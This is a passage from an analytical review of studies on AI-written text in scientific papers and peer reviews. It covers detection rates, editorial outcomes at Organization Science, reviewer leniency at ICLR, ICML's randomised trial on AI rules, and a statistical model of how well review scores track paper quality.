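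Detectors also miss more AI text in technical papers. Huang and colleagues had recent models rewrite passages from arXiv papers and gave Pangram 4 the text extracted from the PDFs. It recognised 69.4% of the AI-written prose and 32.4% of the AI-written proofs. At the prose rate, a paper that is 70% AI text would score about 49%, just too low to count among Emi's 9%. This may affect his figure less, since many ICLR papers contain few formulas and he used a different version of Pangram and read the PDFs in a different way.

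Li and colleagues offer a fairer comparison, because they used the same detector, MELD, on both kinds of text and gave each its own baseline. MELD flagged ICLR review summaries 1.7 times as often as arXiv sections. A real gap remains, but its size is uncertain because the arXiv sections come from many fields that use less AI than machine learning, and a reviewer who has AI write only one part of a review may well choose the summary.

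Authors' and reviewers' different incentives are a plausible cause of the gap. Authors put their names on a paper, often work on it for months and need it to be accepted, while reviewers are anonymous, unpaid and short of time. ICLR's rules cannot explain the gap, since they are stricter for reviewers. Authors can draft with a model if they disclose it. Reviewers can use one for spelling and grammar, but having it write the whole review may break the conference's code of ethics.

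At the journals with comparable data, AI text is more common in papers than in reviews. The AACR's 5% for reviews in 2024 is far below its shares for abstracts and methods sections. At *Organization Science*, more than half of the abstracts submitted by early 2026 showed some AI writing, compared with just over 30% of reviews. A journal editor usually invites a reviewer to judge one manuscript, and a reviewer who is short of time can decline. The AACR also barred reviewers from using AI in late 2023. AI text is therefore not generally more common in reviews than in papers, and the excess at ICLR may be due in large part to how large conferences assign reviews.

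### Submissions to *Organization Science*

Published papers are a poor sample for studying whether AI text is linked to weak work, because editors have already rejected the weakest submissions. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *More Versus Better* by examining all 6,957 first submissions to *Organization Science* from January 2021 to February 2026. As editors of the journal, they also knew the outcome of each manuscript.

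Submissions were 42% higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. The editorial calls the earlier period "before ChatGPT", but its second year came after ChatGPT's release, so the full increase since the release may be larger. The number of manuscripts with little or no AI text in the abstract fell over these years, so all of the net growth came from manuscripts with more AI text.

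Gartenberg and colleagues ran Pangram on the abstracts and sorted the manuscripts into four bands by AI score, from 0% (fully human) to 100% (fully AI-generated). The table covers first submissions since ChatGPT's release. Its last row is calculated from the editorial's counts and excludes reviewed manuscripts that were neither rejected nor invited for revision.

| | Below 15% | 15–30% | 30–70% | Above 70% |
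|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 2,754 | 771 | 717 | 473 |
| Desk-rejected | 43.7% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 69.6% |
| Rejected after review, as a share of those reviewed | 72.5% | 66.2% | 71.6% | 57.6% |
| Invited to revise, as a share of all submissions | 11.9% | 13.1% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| Invited to revise, as a share of those with a decision after review | 22.6% | 24.5% | 15.3% | 15.3% |

Manuscripts with the most AI text did much worse. Editors desk-rejected 69.6% of them, compared with 43.7% of those in the lowest band, and invited revisions for 3.2%, compared with 11.9%. Manuscripts with light use (15–30%) did slightly better than those in the lowest band, but the difference in invitations was well within chance.

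The rejection rate after review in the highest band (57.6%) is misleadingly low because 46 of the 144 manuscripts that editors sent to reviewers had no recorded outcome. Many of these were presumably recent and still under review. Among reviewed manuscripts with a decision, 15.3% received an invitation to revise, compared with 22.6% in the lowest band. Most of the difference between the bands therefore arose before review.

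The lowest band includes authors who used AI. When Gartenberg and colleagues scored 230 full manuscripts section by section, many with low abstract scores had a lot of AI text in the body. The comparison is therefore between papers with heavy AI use in the abstract and a mixture of all the others, which may have made the gap look smaller than it is.

Other venues show a similar pattern. Evanko and Di Natale found that the AACR's journals were substantially more likely to reject manuscripts with AI text before review, wherever the authors worked. Emi found that ICLR 2026 papers with more AI text received lower scores. Li and colleagues divided conference papers into ten groups by the MELD scores of their abstracts. Acceptance was about the same in the first nine groups and lower in the tenth, so the drop was again among the papers with the most AI text.

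### Comparing papers by the same author

Editors may reject papers with more AI text more often because people who write weaker papers use AI more. Suppose hurried authors use AI in 80% of their papers and careful authors in 20%. Editors reject 70% of the hurried authors' papers and 30% of the careful authors' papers, whether or not they contain AI text. If each group submits 100 papers, editors reject 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62% of the papers with AI text and 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 30 = 38% of the others. This 24-point gap is close to the 26 points between the highest and lowest bands at *Organization Science*, although AI affects no decision in the example. Comparing papers with and without AI text by the same author would show no gap.

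When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI text and editors' decisions was no longer statistically significant. The raw gap is therefore weak evidence that using a model harms a given author's chances. The comparison does not rule out an effect, because authors who submitted only once, or used AI equally in all their papers, add nothing to it. The editors also note that decisions may depend partly on who the author is, which could hide an effect of the text.

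Their other results also suggest that part of the gap reflects who uses AI. Before adjusting for authors' locations, an abstract written entirely by AI was 27 to 30 points more likely to end in desk rejection than one with no AI text. Adjusting for whether the whole team was based outside English-speaking countries reduced the difference to 19 points.

Pressure to publish also appears to matter. Many business schools reward articles in a fixed list of journals, and *Organization Science* is on an influential list that the University of Texas at Dallas introduced in 2005. The journal's editors matched 48 schools whose output in the listed journals grew strongly after 2005 with 48 that had a similar earlier record but grew less. After ChatGPT's release, submissions per school rose by about 1.2 papers a year more in the high-growth group than in the other. Almost all of the difference came from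 manuscripts with AI scores above 15%. The editors call their measure of incentives noisy, but a direct effect of AI on the quality of papers would not easily explain this result.

Editors may also have reacted to the writing style. Gartenberg et al. think it unlikely that they and their colleagues recognised these manuscripts as AI-written, but they did not test this, and many readers had learned to spot the style by 2025. If editors dislike AI prose, the rejection rates partly reflect their taste. Newer data will be even harder to interpret because some venues now reject papers simply for containing a lot of AI text.

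None of these outcomes measures whether a paper is correct. The most direct evidence on correctness comes from Huang and colleagues, who had GPT-5.6 judge 1,100 pairs of human- and AI-written proofs. Their detectors flagged correct AI-written proofs only a few points less often than incorrect ones, and flagged none of the incorrect human proofs. The features that identify AI text are thus largely separate from those that make a proof wrong.

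Editors can still use a high AI score as a warning that a manuscript needs a closer look, whatever the cause, but it is a poor reason to reject a particular paper. Editors at *Organization Science* sent 30% of the manuscripts in the highest band to reviewers, so rejecting them all would have removed 144 papers that an editor thought worth reviewing.

### More preprints per author

The growth in submissions at one journal could mean authors are sending it work they would once have sent elsewhere. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked at authors' total output instead. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences and law). They counted an author as an AI adopter from the first preprint whose abstract exceeded a threshold for estimated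 AI text, and compared adopters with similar non-adopters.

After adopting language models, authors posted 36.2% more preprints on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN than expected from the comparison. The increase was largest for authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, ranging from 43.0% on arXiv to 89.3% on bioRxiv. For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it ranged from 23.7% to 46.2%. Names are a crude guide to first language, but we would expect this pattern if models mainly save time on writing in English.

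The way the study dates adoption could exaggerate the increase. If the threshold wrongly flags 5% of abstracts written without AI, an author who posts two preprints has about a 10% chance of being wrongly counted as an adopter, and one who posts ten has about a 40% chance. Prolific authors would therefore be counted as adopters more often, and from the months when they were posting most. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that adoption may depend on productivity and that they have not shown cause and effect. The association stayed positive when they changed the threshold and the detection method, though its size varied.

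An increase in preprints per author could mean better or worse science. A biologist who spends three fewer weeks on a paper's English may run another experiment or split the same results into two papers, and either would give reviewers more to read.

### Polished prose as a sign of good work

Editors and reviewers cannot check every claim in a manuscript, so they also rely on quick cues. Careful prose used to be such a cue, because it took time and usually some command of the subject. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether it still works. They measured the complexity of each abstract with the Flesch reading-ease formula, which rates text as harder when sentences are longer and words have more syllables. As a rough measure of quality, they recorded whether preprints posted since January 2023 had appeared in a journal or conference by June 2024.

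More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among preprints without signs of AI help, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted ones. This reversal appeared in all three archives and in the review scores of the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. It also held for promotional language.

One plausible reason is that complexity now measures how much of the text a model wrote. At *Organization Science*, abstracts in the highest AI band were on average 1.3 standard deviations harder to read than those in the lowest. If hurried authors use AI more heavily, they will tend to produce the most complex AI-assisted prose. The result would then reflect who wrote the papers, and would not show that reviewers dislike complex sentences.

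Reading ease was a weak cue even apart from AI. At *Organization Science*, each standard deviation increase in an abstract's reading ease went with a desk-rejection rate two or three percentage points lower, after adjusting for the AI score. Kusumegi and colleagues found the opposite among preprints written without AI. Both studies use editors' or reviewers' decisions as the measure of quality, so they don't show how well prose predicts whether a paper's results are right.

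An invented example shows what editors could lose. A journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, 500 from authors who write fluent English and 500 from authors who struggle with it. Each group has 100 strong papers and 400 weak ones. The editor sends manuscripts to review only if they are well written:

| | Strong papers, well written | Weak papers, well written |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent authors | 90 of 100 | 240 of 400 |
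| Second-language authors | 50 of 100 | 80 of 400 |

The editor sends out 460 manuscripts, of which 140 are strong. A random selection of 460 would have included only 92 strong ones, so the cue is useful. It is also unfair, because a weak paper by a fluent author (60%) is more likely to reach reviewers than a strong paper by a second-language author (50%).

Suppose that every author uses a model and every manuscript is well written. If the editor has no other cue and still has room for 460, the choice is effectively random. Reviewers see 92 strong papers instead of 140. Even the second-language authors lose slightly, since 46 of their strong papers get through instead of 50. Removing the bias has not helped them, because the editor can also no longer use writing quality to help identify strong papers.

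The outcome changes if the editor spends the time on the methods and results instead. If the editor then passes 80% of strong papers and 37.5% of weak ones, the editor again sends 460 manuscripts to reviewers, but 160 are strong, 80 from each group. Both kinds of author can then expect the same treatment, and reviewers see better papers. This takes more work per manuscript, and the number of manuscripts is growing. *Organization Science* has increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60.

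Kusumegi and colleagues expect that editors short of time may instead judge manuscripts by the authors' reputations and institutions. That would replace a bias towards fluent writers with one towards well-known ones, and many second-language authors would again be at a disadvantage. Hiding authors' names from reviewers, as some venues do, gives little protection if the editor who screens the manuscripts can see them.

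Papers by native and non-native English writers are becoming more similar in language, but there is less sign so far that this helps non-native writers in editorial decisions. *Bridging Language Barriers* (Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell, 2025) classified over a million authors as native or non-native English writers and found that the two groups' vocabularies had become more similar in variety since language models arrived. At *Organization Science*, teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries had a desk-rejection rate about 32 percentage points higher than other teams, even after controlling for readability and AI text. AI text was associated with more desk rejections for both groups. Much of the gap between them may come from topic, theory and method, which smoother English does not change.

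After review, manuscripts with more AI text were rejected more often when the teams were in English-speaking countries, but not when they were elsewhere. Gartenberg and colleagues interpret this as the absence of a double penalty and do not claim a benefit. To find out whether better English helps strong papers by second-language authors, a journal would have to edit the English of a random half of manuscripts before editors saw them, and then compare the decisions.

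## Whether AI assistance changes scores and acceptance

At ICLR, reviewers who used AI gave slightly higher scores than other reviewers gave the same papers. AI may not have caused the difference, because reviewers who use AI may be more generous anyway. ICML's 2026 trial avoided this problem by assigning the rules on AI use at random, and it found almost no change in scores.

### Reviews of the same paper

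If better papers happen to receive more AI-assisted reviews, those reviews will look generous even when they are not. Researchers avoid this by comparing reviews of the same paper.

*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2024) ran the detector GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews for ICLR 2024. It estimated that at least 15.8% of the reviews were AI-assisted, after subtracting the detector's false positive rate of 1.7%, measured on reviews from before ChatGPT. Almost half of the submissions received at least one AI-assisted review.

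Among 3,357 papers with at least one AI-assisted review and at least two human ones, the AI-assisted scores were on average 0.14 points higher than the human ones (95% interval 0.08 to 0.19) on ICLR's scale from 1 to 10. When two reviewers gave the same paper different scores and only one had used AI, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if AI made no difference. The scale allowed only the scores 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so a gap of 0.14 could mean that 7 in 100 AI-assisted reviewers gave a 5 where they would otherwise have given a 3.

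*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* used word rates instead of a detector and added the reviews for ICLR 2025. It also separated papers with substantial AI text from those without, to test whether AI-assisted reviewers favour AI-assisted papers. The table shows the average scores.

| | Human reviews | AI-assisted reviews | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with little or no AI text | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted papers | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

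AI-assisted papers seem to gain 0.38 points more from an AI-assisted reviewer than other papers do, and adjusting for research area does not change this figure. But the averages in each row come from partly different papers. Suppose two AI-assisted papers deserve a 6 and a 3, and every reviewer scores them correctly. If the better paper gets three AI-assisted reviews and one human review, and the weaker paper gets the reverse, the AI-assisted reviews average 5.25 and the human ones 3.75, a gap of 1.5 points that does not come from leniency.

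Among the 10,945 papers that had both kinds of review, AI-assisted reviews scored higher than the others by 0.24 points for papers with little AI text and 0.34 points for AI-assisted papers. Comparing reviews of the same paper reduces the apparent favour towards AI-assisted papers from 0.38 to 0.10 points, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if there were no favour. Even a real difference of 0.10 could occur without favouritism, because AI-assisted papers are more common among weak submissions, and AI-assisted reviewers are more generous to weak papers whether or not those papers are AI-assisted.

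The general leniency of about 0.25 points remains in the within-paper comparison, but it nearly vanishes among accepted papers, which make up most of what NeurIPS and ICML publish. At NeurIPS 2024, human and AI-assisted reviews of papers with little AI text gave average scores of 5.87 and 5.86, so those data alone would show no leniency.

### Other explanations for the higher scores

Comparing reviews of the same paper does not remove differences between the reviewers. Liang and colleagues found more AI text in low-confidence reviews, and an unsure reviewer may both hesitate to reject a paper and ask a chatbot for help. The chatbot would then not be the cause of the higher score.

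The word-rate method has another weakness here because several of the words that models overuse are words of praise. A person who admires a paper is more likely to call it "commendable" or "meticulous", so the method may mistake enthusiastic human reviews for AI-assisted ones. If a fifth of the reviews it flagged were human reviews scoring one point above average, they alone would produce a gap of about 0.2 points. Researchers could check this by applying the method to reviews written before ChatGPT and seeing whether the ones it wrongly flags have higher scores. Russo Latona and colleagues may have found a smaller gap partly because they used GPTZero, which does not rely on a list of adjectives.

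Detection errors unrelated to the score instead make the gap look too small. If 90% of the flagged reviews and 10% of the others really involved AI, the measured gap would be 80% of the true one, so a measured gap of 0.14 points would mean a true gap of about 0.18.

Score changes during the discussion period may also hide part of the gap between the groups. OpenReview overwrites the original scores, so *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* had to use the final ones. It cites research showing that 75% to 81% of reviews never change and that the rest tend to move towards the other reviewers' scores, which would narrow any gap.

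### From scores to decisions

Russo Latona and colleagues tested whether an AI-assisted review helps a paper get accepted. They matched each paper that had exactly one such review with a paper that had the same number of reviews, all human, and identical scores on all but one of them. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted score of 8 might be matched with a paper whose human scores were 5, 6 and 7. When several matches were possible, the researchers chose the paper whose abstract and reviews were most similar in content.

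ICLR accepted papers with an AI-assisted review 3.1 percentage points more often than the papers they were matched with. For borderline pairs, whose shared human scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points. The reported significance levels imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.4 to 5.8 points for all papers and 0.6 to 9.2 for borderline ones. Borderline papers should gain more, since a small change in score can flip the decision, but the intervals are too wide to show that they did.

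The score effect is large enough to explain the acceptance effect, so area chairs need not have been more impressed by AI prose. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* found that each extra point in a paper's average score multiplied its odds of acceptance at ICLR (the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection) by e^3.327, or about 28. An extra 0.14 points on one of four reviews raises the average by 0.035, which multiplies the odds by 1.12, close to the factor of 1.14 that Russo Latona and colleagues measured.

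Area chairs agreed slightly less often with AI-assisted reviewers than with others. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, 77.7% of human reviews agreed with the final decision, compared with 73.8% of AI-assisted ones. The study suggests that human reviews had more influence, but the gap could also arise if AI-assisted reviewers were more lenient, because ICLR rejects most papers and so overrules lenient reviewers more often.

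By the same study's measure, 49% of the metareviews that area chairs wrote for ICLR 2025 contained substantial AI text. Among papers in the same research area with the same average and spread of scores, the odds of acceptance were 24% higher when the metareview was AI-assisted. For a paper with an even chance, that would mean 55% instead of 50%. The study reports the effect as 0.21 ± 0.01 in log-odds, which is implausibly precise, because a logistic regression on 19,000 papers cannot estimate it more precisely than about ±0.06. Even an interval of ±0.1 would exclude zero, however.

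Such an association does not show that AI made area chairs more lenient. They may use a model to write acceptances, which mostly summarise favourable reviews, and write rejections themselves. Lenient area chairs may also use AI more. The problem with words of praise is probably worse for metareviews than for reviews, because acceptances are full of compliments and a short text needs only a few marker words to pass the threshold.

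Area chairs were evidently not copying a model's recommendations. When the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write metareviews from the reviews of 230 papers, it recommended accepting 19.1% of the papers, whereas the conference had accepted 46.5%. If area chairs had followed the model, AI use would have been associated with fewer acceptances.

### ICML's randomised trial

Kim and colleagues compared ICML's ban on AI with its rule allowing AI help with understanding papers and polishing text. They randomised papers and reviewers separately, within the limits of what authors and reviewers had agreed to.

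For the paper-level comparison, they randomly moved 1,686 papers to the ban and left the other 15,191 under the permissive rule. Only reviewers barred from using AI could review papers under the ban, while the other papers could have reviewers under either rule.

| Outcome | AI banned | Limited AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
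| Average review length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Quality rating by area chairs (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The differences in acceptance, scores and confidence are small enough to be due to chance. The acceptance rate was 0.5 percentage points lower when reviewers were allowed limited AI help, with a 95% interval for the difference of about −2.7 to +1.7. Scores were also similar whether none, some or all of a paper's reviewers were allowed to use AI.

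Reviews were about 7% longer when the conference allowed AI, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings, from 0.08 to 0.04 points. Across all the reviews, an extra 1,000 characters went with a rating 0.20 points higher. Kim and colleagues point to an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. The area chairs may have been rewarding length rather than substance.

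The reviewer-level comparison covered 1,008 reviewers under the ban and 912 allowed limited AI help. All had agreed to either rule and were assigned only papers that permitted AI. On the 940 papers with reviews from both groups, the scores differed by 0.002 points (95% interval −0.067 to 0.071). Reviews from the group allowed AI were 199 characters longer, but the area chairs' ratings did not differ. The interval for the ratings included the 0.08 found at paper level, so the two results do not conflict.

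The trial also casts doubt on reviewers' impressions of how AI affected them. In the survey, 57.2% of the ICML reviewers who had used a model said it made them more confident in their evaluations, but the confidence scores on the review forms were almost identical in both randomised comparisons.

### Correcting for reviewers who ignored the rule

The trial tested the effect of rules, and many reviewers did not follow them. A rule that changes the behaviour of only some reviewers will have a diluted effect on the average score. Dividing by the share of reviews that the rule changed gives the effect on those reviews:

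effect per affected review = difference in average score ÷ difference in the share of reviews with AI text

At the paper level, Pangram classified 58.8% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 37.0% when limited AI help was allowed, so the rule changed about 22 in every 100 reviews. Average scores differed by 0.014 points before rounding (95% interval −0.023 to 0.051). Dividing this difference and both ends of its interval by 0.218, the share of reviews changed, gives an effect of 0.06 points per affected review on ICML's 1-to-6 scale, with an interval of about −0.1 to +0.2.

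| | Papers randomised | Reviewers randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference, AI allowed minus banned | 0.014 (−0.02 to 0.05) | 0.002 (−0.07 to 0.07) |
| Difference in share of reviews with AI text | 21.8 points | 12.8 points |
| Effect per affected review | 0.06 (−0.1 to 0.2) | 0.02 (−0.5 to 0.6) |

The reviewer-level comparison is compatible with almost any plausible effect, because it covered fewer papers and the rule changed fewer reviews. The paper-level result is much more informative, but it depends on several assumptions.

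The calculation assumes that the ban affected scores only by changing how reviewers used AI. If the ban also made reviewers feel watched and work more carefully, the estimate would combine that effect with the effect of AI use.

The calculation also treats the 21.8 points as exact, but that figure comes from a sample of 800 reviews and could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 31. At 12 points, the range for the effect would widen to about −0.2 to +0.4. If the ban also prevented some light polishing, most of which Pangram misses, it changed more than 22 in 100 reviews, and the effect on each was smaller.

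The result applies only to reviewers who changed their behaviour because of the rule. About 41% of reviews under the ban still contained AI text, and the reviewers who wrote them would presumably have used AI under either rule. If having models write their reviews led these reviewers to score papers 0.3 points too high, average scores would rise by about 0.12 points under both rules, and the trial would find no difference. One ICML survey respondent reported sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", but the trial cannot measure how common this is among people who break the rules.

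The corrected interval of −0.1 to +0.2 is also consistent with the leniency found at ICLR. ICLR's scale spans nine points and ICML's five, so a gap of 0.25 points at ICLR corresponds to roughly 0.14 at ICML. The trial does rule out much larger effects. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, GPT-4o reviewed ICLR 2025 papers by itself and scored those with little AI text 1.6 points higher than the human reviewers did, equivalent to about 0.9 points at ICML. Reviewers who used AI because the rule allowed it clearly did not raise their scores by that much.

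An experiment that NeurIPS designed for 2026 comes closer to testing AI use itself. For each paper assigned to a participating reviewer, the conference randomly decides whether the reviewer works unassisted, consults a model freely, or consults it with structured guidance. The model is built into OpenReview and the organisers log every exchange, so they can see what reviewers asked for. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing the condition. Reviewers assigned to work unassisted could still open a chatbot elsewhere, which would again shrink the measured differences between conditions.

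### How much luck AI adds

A paper cannot choose its reviewers, so if AI-assisted reviewers are kinder, being assigned one is a stroke of luck. Suppose the whole gap at ICLR is real: 27% of reviews are AI-assisted, each scores 0.25 points higher, and they fall on papers at random. A paper with four reviews then gains 0.07 points on average, and the gain varies between papers with a standard deviation of

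(0.25 ÷ 4) × √(4 × 0.27 × 0.73) ≈ 0.06 points

The table uses the relation between scores and acceptance at ICLR to show how this affects a paper that would have a 50% chance of acceptance without AI-assisted reviews.

| AI-assisted reviews out of four | Share of papers | Gain in average score | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 42% | 0.06 | 55% |
| 2 | 23% | 0.13 | 60% |
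| 3 | 6% | 0.19 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.25 | 70% |

These chances assume that the conference keeps its score cut-off fixed. In practice it would raise the cut-off as scores rose, so papers with no AI-assisted review would have a somewhat less than 50% chance of acceptance.

A difference of 5 or 10 percentage points matters to the author of a borderline paper, but it is small compared with the randomness that peer review already had before AI. Individual scores at ICLR had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, partly because of real differences between papers. If scores for the same paper have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, the average of four reviews has a random error of 0.75 points. Adding the AI variation of 0.06 points raises this to √(0.75² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.752.

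A rough count of changed decisions gives a similar result. Suppose 3% of papers lie within each tenth of a point around the cut-off. Raising the cut-off by 0.07 points would then push about 2% of the papers with no AI-assisted review below it. At ICLR 2025, that would be about 70 of the 11,672 submissions, or 0.6%, and 70 others would take their places. In the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, a second committee rejected half of the papers that the first had accepted. The same rate at ICLR 2025 would reverse more than 1,800 of its 3,704 acceptances.

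The random part would not grow much as more reviewers used AI. It would peak at about 0.06 points when half of the reviews were AI-assisted and then shrink, because every paper would get the same bonus if every reviewer used AI. Leniency that depends on the paper would instead help some kinds of paper consistently.

### AI feedback on draft reviews

In 2025, ICLR tested another use of AI, commenting on reviews that people had already written. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 that looked for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of the model drafted comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or trivial ones, and a fifth formatted the rest. If the comments passed automated quality checks, the system posted them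 about an hour after the reviewer submitted the review. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see them, and the reviewer could ignore them.

The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were selected for feedback. They selected 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews, and the system commented on 18,946 of these. Most of the other selected reviews needed no comments. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those not selected for it.

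Revised reviews were usually clearer. Two AI researchers, without knowing which version was which, preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, although the sample contained only reviews whose reviewers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Selecting reviewers for feedback also lengthened the discussion that followed. Paper authors wrote 6% longer replies to these reviewers, who in turn wrote 5.5% longer answers.

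The feedback had little effect on scores. During the review period, 8.1% of the reviewers who received feedback changed a score, compared with 7.5% of the control group, and the average change did not differ significantly between the groups. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none. The 95% interval for that 1.5-percentage-point difference runs from about −0.3 to +3.3, so the result is consistent with either no effect on acceptance or one as large as Russo Latona and colleagues estimated.

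The system was not designed to change reviewers' opinions. It did not see their scores and was told not to suggest new criticisms. It rarely pointed out misunderstandings because it had to quote a passage from the paper to prove each one, and its corrections did not necessarily help the authors. For example, one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, Meta's family of models. The system pointed to results for Llama 2 in the paper, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

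This experiment makes the ICLR 2025 comparisons harder to interpret. Reviewers adopted at least one suggestion in roughly 4,500 reviews, a tenth of the total, and some pasted in the model's questions word for word. Some of the reviews that *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* counted as AI-assisted may therefore contain AI text from the conference's own tool rather than from a chatbot the reviewer chose to use. *What Happens When Reviewers* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had received the comments and found benefits and tensions, including concerns about fairness and accountability.

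### Same averages, different rankings

Reviews can change considerably without any change in the average score. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* found that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR and NeurIPS devoted a larger share of their sentences to summary and a smaller share to originality. The topics a review raised were only weakly related to its score, so a shift in what reviewers look at could easily go unnoticed in the scores.

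Average scores also don't measure whether reviewers gave the high scores to the right papers. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers and 300 of them get high scores. Of those 300, 60 have serious errors if the reviewers are careful, and 120 do if they are careless. The average score, the spread of scores and the acceptance rate are the same in both cases.

At ICML, the spread of papers' average scores was nearly the same under the AI ban (standard deviation 0.74) as under the rule allowing limited AI help (0.72). This is some evidence that AI did not make the affected reviewers give every paper a similar score. It does not show whether they ranked the papers as well as they would have without AI, because testing that requires a measure of paper quality independent of those reviews.

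## Whether scores still follow the quality of papers

To detect whether reviewers have become worse at ranking papers, researchers need a measure of how closely scores follow quality. Suppose paper i has a true quality qᵢ, and reviewer j gives it the score

scoreᵢⱼ = a + b·qᵢ + eᵢⱼ

The constant a is the reviewers' general generosity. The slope b is the number of points a score rises when quality rises by one unit. The error e covers everything else that moves a score, such as taste, haste or a misread proof. If n reviewers judge each paper and make independent errors, truth-coupling is the correlation between a paper's average score and its quality:

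coupling = b·σq ÷ √(b²·σq² + σe² ÷ n)

Here σq and σe are the standard deviations of quality and error. The formula does not include the generosity a. If AI led every reviewer to score every paper half a point higher, a conference could raise its cut-off by half a point and accept the same papers. AI weakens coupling only if it flattens the slope or adds error.

### One flat reviewer out of three

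Suppose the slope is 0.7, and quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1. With three reviewers, coupling is 0.7 ÷ √(0.49 + 1/3) = 0.77.

If one of the three reviewers gives every paper the same score, only the other two affect the ranking, because the constant score adds the same amount to every average. Coupling falls to 0.7 ÷ √(0.49 + 1/2) = 0.70, the same as with two reviewers. If the conference accepts the top quarter of papers by score, and quality and errors are normally distributed, about 60% of the accepted papers are in the best quarter by quality, down from 65%.

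The table shows what happens to coupling under other kinds of third reviewer.

| Third reviewer | Slope | Error (standard deviation) | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the other two | 0.7 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Same score for every paper | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Scores unrelated to quality | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Tiny differences between papers, mostly in the right order | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| The same reviewer, with differences multiplied by seven | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.80 |

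A reviewer who scores at random does more harm than one who gives every paper a 6, because random scores move papers up and down the ranking. The last two rows concern rating compression, the habit of giving weak and strong papers nearly the same score. Compressed scores may still rank papers well, and a conference could recover that information by rescaling them, but averaging the raw scores loses most of it.

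### What two committees can show

Nobody observes q, but coupling can be measured indirectly by having two committees judge the same papers independently. If their errors are unrelated, the correlation between their average scores equals the coupling squared, which is 0.77² = 0.60 in the example.

The best data come from the two NeurIPS experiments, both from before ChatGPT. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) ran the 2021 experiment as program chairs and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They copied a random tenth of the submissions and gave the copies to separate reviewers and area chairs, who did not know about the duplication. For the 882 papers that remained under review, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before the discussion with authors and 0.586 after. The square roots are 0.76 and 0.77, so the worked example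 resembles a real conference.

The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of the 882 papers (23.0%). Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, compared with 77% under random decisions. The worked example implies about 47%.

In 2014, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, warn that because each committee accepted only about 43 papers, the share of acceptances on which two committees would agree could be anywhere from 38% to 64%. The 2021 experiment, which was five times as large, found no sign that reviewing had become less consistent, although submissions had grown more than fivefold. Its agreement figures may be slightly low because some authors put less effort into answering reviewers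 who had given them lower scores.

Part of the disagreement came from missed errors. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs the other committee's reviews, some found that one committee had spotted a wrong proof, a flawed method or close earlier work that the other had missed. The program chairs rejected four papers for a fatal flaw after one committee had recommended acceptance. Those four cases are about 1% of the 401 recommendations to accept, and they don't include flaws that both committees missed.

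Agreement between committees sets only an upper limit on coupling. Cortes and Lawrence write that "Consistency does not imply correctness", noting that two committees could agree perfectly by counting each paper's references. Suppose the slope on quality is really 0.5, and all reviewers share a preference for fluent prose that affects scores independently of quality, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Two committees would still correlate at 0.60, but coupling would be 0.55, below the upper limit of 0.77. If many reviewers consulted the same chatbot, agreement between committees could rise as coupling fell.

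Data from a single committee can overstate agreement too. Cortes and Lawrence divided the 2014 scores into a part common to all of a paper's reviewers, each reviewer's general severity, and each reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so personal opinion made up about half the variation after correcting for severity. These variances imply a correlation of 0.75 between averages of three reviewers, far above the 0.55 that the committees reached, possibly because reviewers on the same committee influence each other and the calculation treats their shared opinion as quality. ICLR data have the same weakness, because each paper has only one committee.

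### Stand-ins for quality

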